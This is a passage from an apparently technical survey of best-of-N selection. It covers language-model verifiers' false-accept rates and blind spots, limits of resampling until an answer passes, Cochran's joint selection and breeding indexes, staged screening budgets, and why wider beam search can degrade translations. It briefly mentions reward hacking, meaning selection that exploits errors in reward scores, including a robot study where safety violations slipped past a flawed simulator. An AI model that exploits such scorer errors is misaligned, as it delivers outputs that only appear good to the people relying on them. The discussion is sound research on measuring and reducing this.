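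Blind spots are harder to measure. With five verdicts per answer, Han could barely distinguish a simulation in which 10% of wrong answers always passed from one in which those answers passed 97% of the time. Fifty verdicts per answer made the difference clear. The difference hardly matters for a short series, because an answer that passes each gate 97% of the time has a 74% chance of passing ten gates.

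### What real verifiers let through

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed published verdicts from eight language-model judges, which are close to the data that Han's method needs. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. If the judges were independent and had the same average acceptance rate, 51%, only about 15% would pass that many.

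Iyengar combined the judges by majority vote, so these results don't directly show how a series of gates would perform. Going from one judge call to nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Final accuracy hardly changed. In a series where every judge must accept an answer, adding judges could not raise the acceptance of wrong answers, but the wrong answers that most judges accept would be the last ones removed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls improved accuracy by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64. Whether extra calls correct mistakes or repeat them can therefore depend on the task.

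*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), which Han cites as evidence of large blind spots, measures a different kind of blind spot. The experiment placed identical errors either in a model's own unfinished reply or in a user's message, and it defined the *blind spot* as the proportional drop in the correction rate when the error is in the model's own reply. A model that corrects 60% of the errors in users' messages and 21% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

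Han describes this figure as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking. But Tsui inserted the errors deliberately, and the models were continuing a reply, not judging a finished answer. A gate usually receives the answer as outside text, and the models did better in that condition. In a further test, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of errors that models had made themselves but that were presented as someone else's. That is discouraging, but it isn't a false-accept rate either, because a verifier can reject an answer without being able to correct it.

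Some of these failures are easy to fix. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. A model may therefore contain the knowledge needed to catch an error it misses, and a small change to a verifier's instructions might remove part of a blind spot that looks permanent.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, directly measured false-accept rates in a system that saves money by having a cheap model answer each question first. A verifier then either accepts the answer or passes the question to an expensive model. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini as the verifier accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a cheap model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. Better models' mistakes seem to be more convincing, although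 the rates for the three largest models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, were too close to separate.

On harder problems answered by a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while the stronger GPT-4.1 accepted about 5%. Getting below 5% with GPT-4o mini would take four runs in series even if its errors were independent across runs, and shared errors would increase the number of runs needed.

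Rajput and colleagues argue that the stronger verifier, GPT-4.1, cancels the savings because it sends 46% of questions to the expensive model. But the cheap model got 39% of all questions wrong, so even a perfect verifier would have sent that many. The figures imply that GPT-4.1 rejected about 15% of the right answers. Most of the extra expense therefore comes from the cheap model's errors.

The team also retrained the cheap model on corrections of its rejected answers to improve it, but this made it worse. The verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate rose from 14% to as much as 32%. These numbers come from a single training run, but the gap is large. A system's gates can't detect errors that they all accept, so someone has to check a sample of the accepted answers by other means.

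A simulation in the same paper comes closest to a series of accept-or-reject checks. One simulated verifier accepted 76% of wrong answers. Four verifiers with independently placed blind spots, any one of which could reject an answer, together accepted 40% but required four times as many verifier calls. Each blind spot covered 70% of cases, so all four would overlap in about 24%. The acceptance rate was higher than that because the verifiers also accepted some wrong answers outside their blind spots.

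Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had already found in *Variation in Verification* that stronger models' errors are harder to detect, using 15 language models both to write and to verify answers to 12 sets of questions. They also found that verifiers recognize right answers less reliably on hard problems. This supports the two-sided model, in which some right answers are much more likely to pass than others. A long series of gates would tend to discard right answers to hard questions, which may be the most valuable.

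### Retrying until an answer passes

Developers often have a system generate answers until one passes the gates. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false accepts limit what this can achieve, however many answers the system generates. With enough attempts, some answer will almost certainly pass, but the extra attempts don't make a passing answer more likely to be right.

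They tested this on short programming tasks, using each task's original tests as the gate and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were right. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. They also penalized wrong programs that passed the gate. When that penalty was four times the reward for a right program, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even though the attempts carried no penalty.

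The share of wrong programs among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts. Easy tasks usually get a correct program early, so the tasks still without an accepted program after many attempts are mostly hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. This resembles Han's effect, but here the selection acts on tasks rather than answers.

For a single task, Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance that the system returns a right answer within N attempts. If an attempt is accepted with probability s, and is both right and accepted with probability a, the chance is

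(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The chance of returning a right answer is a/s, the share of accepted answers that are right, times the chance that at least one attempt passes. An extra gate usually raises a/s, but it lowers s, the chance that a given attempt passes every gate, unless it accepts everything. With Aksu's example gates and one attempt, a system with one gate returns a right answer 44% of the time, and a system with five independent gates does so 18% of the time. With 16 attempts, the figures are 83% and 96%. Extra gates therefore suit systems that can make many attempts.

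The same trade-off appears with real software repairs. When a system had only one attempt, a language-model gate lowered the share of faults fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the gate rejected some correct repairs and the system had no further attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method, which learns from a small labelled sample, produced a plan with no gate for one attempt, a lenient gate for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

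Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs are more often accepted. On one set of programming tasks, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weaker models' accepted programs are wrong. Both findings can hold because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose a strong model is correct 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak model is correct 15% of the time and 3% of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 15% of the weak model's.

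A developer who upgrades the model therefore has to measure the gates again. If a gate is a reward model with a minimum score, the developer can compensate by adjusting that minimum, which isn't possible with a fixed set of tests. At a fixed minimum, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from the stronger of two Llama models. When Iyengar set the minimum so that 90% of each Llama model's right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the stronger one.

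The limit matters less when the tests are better. On programming-contest tasks, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) finds only 4 wrong repairs among 216 that passed the tests but differed from the reference solution, and it cites a rate of 6.5% for a different sample of 101. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) finds that language-model verifiers improve with repeated evaluation, finer scoring scales and separate criteria. Separate criteria may help a verifier catch problems that a general check would miss.

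Developers can also build a new gate from the errors that passed the old one. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes adding 493 tests to 143 software-repair tasks. Each new test had to reject a wrong repair that had passed the original tests and accept the task's other passing repairs, except those also known to be wrong. The new tests rejected 264 of the 484 wrong repairs that had passed the original tests. This rate probably overestimates how well the tests would catch future errors, because the developers wrote them with known failures in mind. Another 81 tasks got no new tests, mostly because the reference solution was the only correct repair, so there was no other correct repair to show that a new test was fair.

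## Choosing stage by stage or on all scores at once

A gate uses only its own verdict, and the second selector in a tournament cascade uses only its own score. A system that has every score for every candidate can instead use all the scores in a single choice, which is called *joint selection*. Statisticians and breeders compared the two approaches decades before language models existed, and most of their results apply here too.

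### The best use of several scores

Suppose someone measures a large number of candidates and can keep a fixed fraction of them. William Cochran proved in *Improvement by Means of Selection* (1951) that ranking the candidates by their expected quality given all the measurements, and keeping the top of that ranking, gives the highest average quality among those kept.

The proof works by swapping candidates. Let c be the expected quality of the last candidate that this rule keeps. Any other rule that keeps the same fraction must leave out some candidates with expected quality above c and keep equally many below it. Replacing those lower candidates with the ones left out can only raise the average. The proof doesn't assume normal distributions or independent errors, but it does require the expected quality for every combination of scores, which a developer has to estimate from candidates with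 known true quality.

If quality and scores are jointly normal, expected quality is a weighted sum of the scores. Let ρA and ρB be the correlations of the scores from selectors A and B with true quality, and r the correlation between the two scores. The weights are then

weight on A = (ρA − r·ρB) / (1 − r²)

weight on B = (ρB − r·ρA) / (1 − r²).

B's weight is negative if ρB is less than r·ρA, which is nearly the condition under which B does harm as the second selector in a tournament. In the example where B does harm, with ρA = 0.8, ρB = 0.3 and r = 0.6, the weights are 0.97 and −0.28. Among answers with the same A score, those with higher B scores are worse on average, so the best rule subtracts part of B's score. Using this rule to choose among all 256 answers gives an average quality of 2.35 standard deviations, compared with 2.26 for A alone and 1.37 for the cascade, which favors high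 B scores.

### Two ways in which stages lose quality

A cascade can do worse than Cochran's rule because the first stage discards some good candidates before the second selector scores them. It can also do worse because the second stage ignores the first score.

Ignoring the first score may discard useful information, even though the survivors all have high first scores. Cochran calculated how much a score's correlation with quality falls among the candidates selected by it. A score with a correlation of 0.8 in the whole pool has a correlation of 0.38 among its top 1%. In the same normal model, a fresh score with the same accuracy and independent errors would have a correlation of 0.65 among those candidates.

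But 0.38 is still above zero. Selection doesn't change what a given score implies about quality, so the best weights for the two scores are the same before and after the first stage. The first score varies less among the survivors, so it determines the outcome of fewer comparisons.

Cochran also gives the gain from two stages when everything is normally distributed. Suppose the first stage keeps candidates whose A score exceeds a, the second keeps those whose B score exceeds b, and a fraction P passes both. The average quality of the survivors, in standard deviations, is

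gain = [ρA·z(a)·Q(b|a) + ρB·z(b)·Q(a|b)] / P.

Here z is the height of the standard normal curve, and Q(b|a) is the probability that a candidate's B score exceeds b when its A score is exactly a. Q(a|b) is the same with the roles reversed. The formula also gives the gain when the second stage uses both scores, with the weighted sum in place of B's score. Using both scores removes the loss from ignoring the first score, and it requires no extra scoring because the system already has that score.

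The table applies this idea to the tournament from the section on two selectors, with 16 groups of 16 answers, ρA = ρB = 0.7, and independent errors. The figures are calculated from the normal model and corrected for the skew of the group winners' scores.

| Procedure | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| A alone chooses among all 256 | 1.98 |
| A picks 16 group winners, then B alone chooses | 2.14 |
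| A picks 16 group winners, then A and B together choose | 2.25 |
| A and B together choose among all 256 | 2.29 |

Joint selection beats the ordinary cascade by 0.15, of which 0.11 comes from using A's score in the final choice and 0.04 from not discarding 240 answers early. Keeping the 16 answers with the highest A scores in the whole pool, instead of one from each group, would recover part of the 0.04.

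Joint selection adds little when the selectors carry nearly the same information. If the two selectors share most of their errors, so that r = 0.9, joint selection gives 2.03, barely more than the 1.98 from A alone.

### Selection indexes and culling in breeding

Breeders select plants and animals on several traits at once, such as the yield and protein content of wheat. *A further examination of the relative efficiency of three methods of selection* (Young, 1961) compares three ways of doing so. *Index selection* ranks animals by a weighted sum of their traits. *Independent culling* sets a minimum for each trait and rejects any animal that misses one. *Tandem selection* works on one trait at a time over successive generations. Hazel and Lush showed in 1942 that, for uncorrelated traits of equal importance, index selection is the most efficient of the three and tandem selection the least.

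In breeding, each trait is part of what the breeder wants, while in best-of-N selection two selectors usually estimate the same quality. The mathematics is nearly the same, however, because in the general formulas of *Genetic gains under three methods of selection* (Finney, 1962), a measurement matters only through its covariances with the total value and with the other measurements.

Young finds that with two equally important, uncorrelated traits, selecting on the index gains 41% more per generation than selecting on one trait. The index's advantage over culling is smaller and depends on how strict the selection is. The table shows it for a breeder who chooses the best possible minimum for each trait.

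| Share of animals kept | Equally important traits | One trait twice as important | One trait three times as important |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19% | 11% | 5% |
| 50% | 18% | 9% | 5% |
| 20% | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| 5% | 9% | 7% | 5% |

When one trait matters much more than the other, culling does almost as well as the index because the best minimums put nearly all of the selection on that trait. If the breeder keeps 5% of the animals and one trait is three times as important as the other, the best minimums keep about 6% on the important trait and 83% on the other.

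Correlation between the traits has a larger effect. With equally important traits and a tenth of the animals kept, the index beats culling by 3% if the correlation is 0.5 and by 22% if it is −0.5. Joint selection therefore helps most when the scores are negatively correlated. Two selectors that both track quality usually have positively correlated scores. In the 256-answer example, joint selection beat the cascade by 7%.

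A simulation of plant breeding over many generations, *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling* (2021), found that the index did at least as well as culling, and clearly better when the minimums were poorly chosen. An index is more likely to keep a plant that is outstanding in one trait and average in another. A cascade has the same weakness as culling, because it discards an answer with a mediocre first score even if its second score would have been excellent.

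Finney suggests that culling may compare better when a breeder wants to maximize one trait while keeping the risk low that another falls below a limit. This goal isn't a weighted sum, so the usual argument for the index doesn't apply. A developer who wants the most helpful answer that is also safe has a goal of this kind.

Finney also warns that formulas based on normal distributions usually overestimate the gain from later rounds of selection. Whether they do depends on how strict the later round is. If a selector keeps the best tenth and then the best half of those by the same score, the normal formula gives an average score of 2.08, above the exact 2.06. If it keeps the best tenth in both rounds, the formula gives 2.48, below the exact 2.67.

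### When a more accurate second test makes things worse

In the examples so far, adding a second selector that was as good as the first and had independent errors improved the result. *Dynamic screening* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2022) shows that even a more accurate second test can lower the average quality of accepted candidates.

In their example, a government can give preventive treatment to 5% of a population and wants to treat the people at highest risk of infection. Risk is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first test is off by up to 0.25 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. The second is off by up to 0.2. In the two-stage procedure, the government keeps the 10% with the highest results on the first test, then chooses half of them using only the second test.

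The average risk of the people treated is slightly lower with two tests than with one. The table gives the averages for this example and some alternatives.

| Procedure | Average risk of those treated |
|---|---|
| First test only | 0.925 |
| First test passes 10%, second test alone decides | 0.922 |
| Second test only, given to everyone | 0.933 |
| First test passes 10%, both results decide | 0.935 |
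| Both tests given to everyone, both results decide | 0.945 |
| No errors | 0.975 |

In the two rows where both results decide, each test result rules out any risk below a certain level. The calculation takes the higher of each person's two levels, and the government treats the people for whom it is highest. This isn't quite the best possible rule, but it turns the harm into a gain. The second test did harm only because the government ignored the first result when making the final choice.

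To see why ignoring the first result makes selection so much worse here, suppose the government uses the first test twice, with independent errors and the same pass mark. Passing twice is harder than passing once, so the government has to lower the pass mark to fill the same number of places. A single test that accepts 1% of people can exclude everyone with a risk below 0.90, but with two tests some people with a risk of only about 0.80 get through. The average risk of those treated falls from 0.967 to 0.951. If the government accepts more than about 10% of people, two tests give a higher average than one.

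Lagziel and Lehrer prove general versions of both results. For any bounded distributions of quality and error, one test beats two if the share accepted is small enough, provided that both stages reject a meaningful share of candidates. This holds even if the second test is much more accurate than the first, as long as the second also accepts a meaningful share of those who reach it. If the share accepted is large enough, two equally accurate tests with the same pass mark beat one. These proofs assume that the two tests' errors are independent and that each stage uses only the result of its own test.

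In the normal model, the cascade instead did better than A alone under strict selection, with a quality of 2.14 compared with 1.98. The results differ because, when errors are bounded, a first score close to the maximum guarantees a candidate close to the best, and the second stage loses this guarantee. Normal errors have no maximum, so even a very high first score leaves substantial error for a second selector to correct. Learned selectors are probably even further from the bounded case, since their most extreme scores are often their least reliable.

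Lagziel and Lehrer prove that selection approaches perfection as the number of stages grows without limit, provided the total share accepted stays fixed. This holds even if every stage has errors of the same size, and using the same pass mark or the same pass rate throughout is enough. With 100 stages and 5% accepted overall, each stage rejects only 3% of the candidates it receives. Quality can therefore fall when a second stage is added and rise again with many more.

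The theorem assumes fresh, independent errors at every stage, so it does not contradict the ceiling on gates that share a blind spot. Iyengar points out that repeated verifier calls on the same candidate are not independent. If part of a verifier's error is the same on every call, many stages remove only the part that varies. The series then approaches a perfect ranking by the sum of quality and the permanent error, so an answer that always fools the verifier still gets through.

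### Dividing a budget between cheap and expensive scores

The main reason to select in stages is that accurate scores tend to take more resources. Suppose that writing an answer and scoring it with A together take 1 unit, a score from B takes 16 units, and 512 units are available. As before, both selectors' scores have a correlation of 0.7 with quality, and their errors are independent. A picks one winner from each of several equal-sized groups, B scores those winners, and the final choice uses both scores. The table gives approximate results from the normal model.

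| Answers written | Answers scored by B | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0 | 2.13 |
| 448 | 4 | 2.31 |
| 384 | 8 | 2.33 |
| 256 | 16 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 30 | 1.66 |

Full joint selection, in the last row, does worst because the budget covers only 30 answers. The best of these divisions spends a quarter of the budget on B, but spending an eighth does almost as well. The saving depends on using A's score along with B's in the final choice. With 256 answers and 16 finalists, choosing among the finalists by B's score alone gives 2.14, about the same as spending the whole budget on A.

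Plant breeders still solve this problem with Cochran's formula. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection* (Marulanda, Mi and colleagues, 2021) considers a hybrid wheat programme with a budget equal to the cost of 10,000 field plots. Testing a plant line's genes costs as much as two plots, while a field trial uses plots at several locations. The paper's software tries every feasible combination of numbers of lines, locations and test partners, and keeps the one with the highest expected gain.

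Marulanda and colleagues find that a genetic test followed by one round of field trials gives more gain per year than two rounds of field trials. This holds at every test accuracy they considered, from 0.1 to 0.7. A shorter breeding cycle also raises gain per year, so the result doesn't mean that a genetic test with an accuracy of 0.1 selects as well as a field trial. They also find that the standard indexes outperform culling in these staged programmes, so breeders can combine traits within each stage while delaying the expensive measurements.

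For accept-or-reject gates, Aksu's rule is to spend the next unit of money on whichever step adds the most to the log-odds of a right answer per unit of cost. A gate that multiplies the odds by 4 for 1 unit adds 1.39, while one that multiplies them by 20 for 5 units adds only 0.60 per unit. The cheaper gate therefore comes first, but running it a second time may add much less if it repeats the same mistakes. A developer has to measure each gate's gain on the candidates that reach it.

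A system can also decide during selection which candidates to check further. Tomihari and Ichikawa have a verifier judge every candidate once against each item on a list of criteria. They use the remaining budget for judgments that are uncertain, take little compute and could change the ranking, especially for candidates close to being selected. The verifier then compares the top two candidates directly, in both orders in case it is biased towards whichever comes first. Because the first judgments don't eliminate any candidates, a single early mistake is easier to correct.

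*Flash-BoN* compared several ways of allocating a judging budget across generated images and video. Scoring every candidate individually and then comparing the survivors in pairs worked best, and more comparisons led to better choices. A knockout bracket needed very little judging, but one wrong judgment in an early round could permanently eliminate the best candidate.

### A screen that saved four fifths of the runs

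*Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) tests how much a good first stage can save, using runs in which an AI agent failed a task. Each candidate repair replaces one action at one step and then lets the agent continue. The best way to score a repair is to run the agent from that point several times and count how often it succeeds, but this requires many runs for every candidate.

Their first stage used a planning program with access to the full state of the simulated household where the agent worked. At each of three points in the failed run, the program identified the best next action, and they discarded all other repairs. They then ran the agent ten times with each remaining repair and ten times with each original action, and chose the repair with the largest estimated improvement.

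On 30 failures where at least one repair was known to help, this method used 60 runs per failure, 19% as many as full selection. The repairs it chose raised the agent's chance of success by only 0.009 less than those chosen by full selection.

The two stages worked well together because they supplied different information. The program's action was the best repair in 29 of the 30 cases. But only the agent's own runs could show at which point in the run a repair would help most, and the improvement from the best repair differed by 0.51 on average across the three points.

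Liao and Liang also tested the screen on 60 failures not selected for being repairable. With five runs per surviving repair, the planning program's screen lost 0.04 compared with full selection. A screen that kept a language model's first proposal at each point lost 0.55. The program's screen kept the best repair in 81% of cases, while the language model's screen kept it in 22%, and further runs can't recover a repair that the first stage has discarded.

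The screen was much less useful in a simulated online shop. There it kept an action calculated from the location of the right product, but that action was the best repair in only 20% to 29% of cases. For one of the two agents tested, the screen lost 0.26 in reward, twice as much as running each repair once without randomness. A developer therefore has to measure how often the best candidate survives the first stage for each kind of task.

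In a small grid world, the screen beat full selection by 0.02 with 29% as many runs. Liao and Liang attribute this to the removal of noisy candidates. With only five runs per repair, a poor repair can look best by luck, and screening leaves fewer of these. The result is consistent with Cochran's theorem because full selection used only the run results and ignored the screen's information.

Using more computing time in the second stage helps only if that stage measures the right thing. Liao and Liang also had a larger model carry out the repairs intended for a smaller one. Choosing repairs based on twenty runs each of the larger model worked about as well as choosing them based on a single run each of the smaller one, but took more than 30 times as much computing time. Some repairs that helped the larger model did not help the smaller one.

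### Joint selection with several learned scores

The first systematic test of joint selection against overoptimization came from Coste and colleagues in 2023. As the section on two selectors described, they ranked answers by the mean of five reward models' scores, by the lowest score, or by the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, and only the plain mean led to overoptimization when some training labels were wrong. The penalized score was

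combined score = mean − λ × variance of the five scores.

With reward models of 44 million parameters, the three methods improved the final gold score by around 30% over the average single model, and by around 75% with the wrong labels included. Four reward models did about as well as five, and the penalty worked for most reasonable values of λ.

The mean is the best combination if the scores are normal and the reward models are equally good, so the advantage of the other two methods suggests that the errors were not normal. If one reward model occasionally gives a bad answer an enormous score, then of two answers with the same mean, the one whose scores are closer together is probably better. Cochran's rule still holds, but expected quality is no longer a weighted sum of the scores.

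Ranking by the lowest score is also equivalent to a series of gates. An answer's lowest score exceeds a given level only if all five scores do, so picking the answer with the highest minimum is like raising the pass mark of five gates together until one answer remains. In Lagziel and Lehrer's model, this rule does worse than a single test when selection is strict. It did well for Coste and colleagues because a high score from one of their reward models did not guarantee quality. The right way to combine scores therefore depends on how reliable the highest scores are.

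Developers can also fit the weights to data. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combine several reward models in a logarithmic opinion pool, which takes a weighted sum of the logarithms of the models' probabilities. They report that calibrating the weights made selection more robust to reward hacking (exploiting errors in a score) while preserving performance.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tried a similar calibration on simulated robots, where a safety score and a task score can conflict. At each decision, a model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator predicted the result of each and scored it separately for avoiding safety violations and for progress on the task. The system executed the sequence with the highest equally weighted sum of the two scores. To study selector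 errors, the team made the simulator mispredict object positions or the arm's response to commands. The selector was a flawed simulation rather than a learned model, but the team controlled its errors.

Across 60 tasks without selection, the robot completed 43.8% safely, and 10.3% of its attempts involved a violation. The table gives the results with 75 candidates per decision.

| Simulator used for selection | Completed safely | Attempts with a violation |
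|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Flawed, average of three kinds of error | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Khattar and colleagues also examined a staged alternative called *safety-first selection*. It discards every candidate with a predicted violation, then picks the remaining candidate with the highest task score. Unlike the weighted sum, this rule never accepts a predicted violation in exchange for more progress.

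Safety-first selection does not protect against violations that the simulator fails to predict. When the predicted object positions contained errors, it chose an action with an unpredicted violation in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. Part of this rise may be because the count excludes decisions in which no candidate looked safe, and there were 268 of these with 5 candidates.

The weighted sum had the same problem when the simulator mispredicted the arm's movements. As the number of candidates grew, unpredicted violations rose from 17 to 50 for one kind of error and from 16 to 42 for the other. Switching to safety-first selection would not have changed any of these choices, because staged and joint selection differ only when the safety score detects a danger. If the candidate with the highest sum has no predicted violation, it must also have the highest task score among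 the candidates that look safe, so both rules pick it.

The team then tried to improve the weighted sum at 75 candidates. Soft selection sometimes picks a candidate other than the top scorer. At the best setting for each of the two kinds of movement error, it raised safe completion by about 4 percentage points. It made little difference when the simulator mispredicted object positions.

Fitted weights gave mixed results. On one group of difficult tasks near people, where the simulated arm responded too strongly, raising the number of candidates from 30 to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% without fitted weights but raised it from 80% to 86% with them. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, soft selection completed 48.8% of attempts safely with fitted weights, compared with 54.2% with equal weights. For both errors, the team had fitted the weights on only three tasks, which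 may not have represented the others well.

For errors in object positions, the fitting procedure gave the safety score a weight of zero. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. The procedure maximized the average of safety and progress, and the safety score was very noisy, so zero can be the best weight for that objective. It is still wrong for a developer who needs to keep violations below a fixed limit, which is the kind of goal that Finney excluded from the case for an index.

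## Why a wider beam search can give worse output

Beam search selects among partial outputs at every step, usually with the same scorer each time. It is therefore a cascade with as many selection stages as the output has steps. A wider beam keeps more partial outputs, so it usually finds a final output with a higher score. In machine translation, however, the output often got worse as the beam got wider.

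### Beam search on a small tree

A beam search of width k starts from an empty text. At each step, it extends each text it has kept with every possible next token, scores the results, and keeps the k texts with the highest scores. It stops extending a finished text but keeps it as long as its score is among the top k. The score is usually the text's log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gave to its tokens. With k = 1, beam search is greedy decoding.

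In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) use a toy model to illustrate what can go wrong. The model translates the French phrase "un hélicoptère" ("a helicopter") word by word. The probabilities in the table are illustrative.

| First word | Second word | Probability of the translation |
|---|---|---|
| a (0.6) | helicopter (0.6) | 0.36 |
| a (0.6) | chopper (0.3) | 0.18 |
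| a (0.6) | whirlybird (0.1) | 0.06 |
| an (0.4) | autogyro (1.0) | 0.40 |

Greedy decoding keeps "a" after the first step and then returns "a helicopter", with a probability of 0.36. A beam of width 2 keeps both "a" and "an", compares all four translations, and returns "an autogyro", with a probability of 0.40. An autogyro is a different kind of aircraft, so the wider search finds a more probable but worse translation.

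The toy model has processed only "un" when it chooses "a" or "an" as the first word, so it makes "an" too probable. It can't correct this when it reaches "hélicoptère", because only one word can follow "an", and that word must have probability 1. The probability of "a" is split among the three words that can follow it. This effect is called *label bias*.

Each step of a beam search resembles the first stage of a filter cascade, except that the model then extends the survivors. In the example, the narrow search discards "an" before the scorer can make its mistake. A single choice among all four complete translations would return "an autogyro", so choosing in stages gives a better result here than choosing once. This is consistent with Cochran's proof that one choice using all the information is best, because his rule ranks candidates by expected quality, and a translation's probability is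 not its expected quality.

Beam width can also affect when the search stops. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a version that stops as soon as the highest-scoring text is complete. According to *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022), widely used programs instead stop once they have found k complete texts, where k is the beam width. They then return the best of these and discard the unfinished ones.

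### The decline in translation quality

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that neural translation systems can get worse as the beam widens. Older statistical systems usually improved with wider beams, though with diminishing returns. Koehn and Knowles tested neural systems for eight language pairs and measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's words and phrases match a human one. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian, and in almost every case quality fell beyond it. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) named this decline the "beam search curse".

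Quality fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. Every extra token lowers a text's log-probability, so short texts have an advantage. Koehn and Knowles tried to remove this advantage by dividing each score by the length of the text, a method called *length normalization*. This raised the best quality for five of the eight language pairs and moved the best width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but quality still fell at larger widths.

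Murray and Chiang attribute the short translations to label bias. A model ends a text by producing an end marker. Nothing can follow the marker, so if the model makes it slightly too probable at some point, no later step can correct the error. In one of their examples, about British rowers winning Olympic gold, the model gave the empty translation a log-probability of −10.1, and the correct translation fell below that by its third token. But the empty translation ranked only 622nd at the first step, so any beam narrower than 622 discarded it immediately.

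The table shows their results for translation from Russian to English. The length column compares the length of the output with that of the human translations, and the last column shows BLEU after they added a fixed reward per word to the score.

| Beam width | BLEU | Relative length | BLEU with word reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 | 26.5 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 0.84 | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 25.7 |

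At width 1,000, 37.3% of the translations were empty. The word reward removed nearly all of the decline and also improved the results at width 10. Murray and Chiang adjusted the reward until the translations were about as long as the human ones. The right value fell from 0.72 at width 10 to 0.56 at width 1,000, so a developer who changes the width has to adjust the reward again.

A small English-to-French system provides further evidence that length was the main problem. At width 10, its translations were 3% too long. As the beam widened to 100, they shrank to the right length and the BLEU score rose from 25.8 to 26.1. At width 200, they were 8% too short and BLEU had fallen to 24.3.

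### Search errors that hide model errors

A beam search can go wrong in two ways. A *search error* occurs when the search fails to find the text that the model scores highest. A *model error* occurs when the model scores a worse text above a better one, so it is a kind of selector error. In the helicopter example, greedy decoding makes a search error by missing "an autogyro", and this hides the model error of scoring "an autogyro" above "a helicopter".

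Measuring search errors requires knowing which text has the highest score, but there are far too many possible texts to score them all. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a program that finds the highest-scoring text without scoring every one. Adding tokens can only lower a text's log-probability, so once a search has found one complete translation, it can discard every partial translation with a lower score. The program uses the score of beam search's result as its first cutoff and explores every partial translation it can't discard. They ran it on 2,169 sentences that a standard model translated from English to German.

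| Search | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model's most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences, and for nearly all sentences longer than 40 tokens. A beam of width 10 never returned an empty translation, because search errors kept it from finding one. Widening the beam to 100 removed few search errors, and 53.6% of sentences still had them. A larger, more accurate model still gave its highest score to an empty translation for 25.8% of sentences.

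Banning empty translations didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be more than a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable ones were still only 30% to 50% as long. They also ran exact search with the length fixed to that of the translation found by width-10 beam search, which was feasible for about half of the sentences. On those sentences, both methods scored 37.0 BLEU. Most of the damage therefore came from comparing translations of different lengths.

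Length normalization made exact search return translations of about the right length, but their BLEU score was 36.4, still slightly below the 37.0 from an ordinary beam of width 10. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes using search errors to correct model errors as "fighting fire with fire". In its example, a sentence says that a woman's husband is a former Tory councillor. Greedy decoding includes his party, while a wide beam finds a shorter, more probable translation that leaves it out.

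Wider beams don't always reduce quality. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021) tested models that produce inflected forms of words, one character at a time, and found no decline as the beam widened. The models were of the same general type as those used for translation, so neither beam search nor that type of model always causes the decline. It depends on which errors the scorer makes and whether a wider search can reach them.

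### Why narrow beams avoid the worst texts

Besides short translations, wide beams also find copies of the source sentence. Models learn to copy because some training data contains source sentences that someone copied instead of translating. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that copies made up 2.6% of an English-to-French model's output with greedy decoding and 3.5% at width 20. In another experiment, with copies added to 10% of the training data, accuracy more than halved at every tested width except 1.

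Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, offer an explanation that covers both kinds of failure. Across three text-generation tasks, they found that wide beams favour texts with a very improbable token near the start, followed by much more probable ones. An early end marker is an extreme case, because nothing follows it. Copying probably fits too, since the first copied word is unlikely in a translation but the rest are easy to predict once copying has begun.

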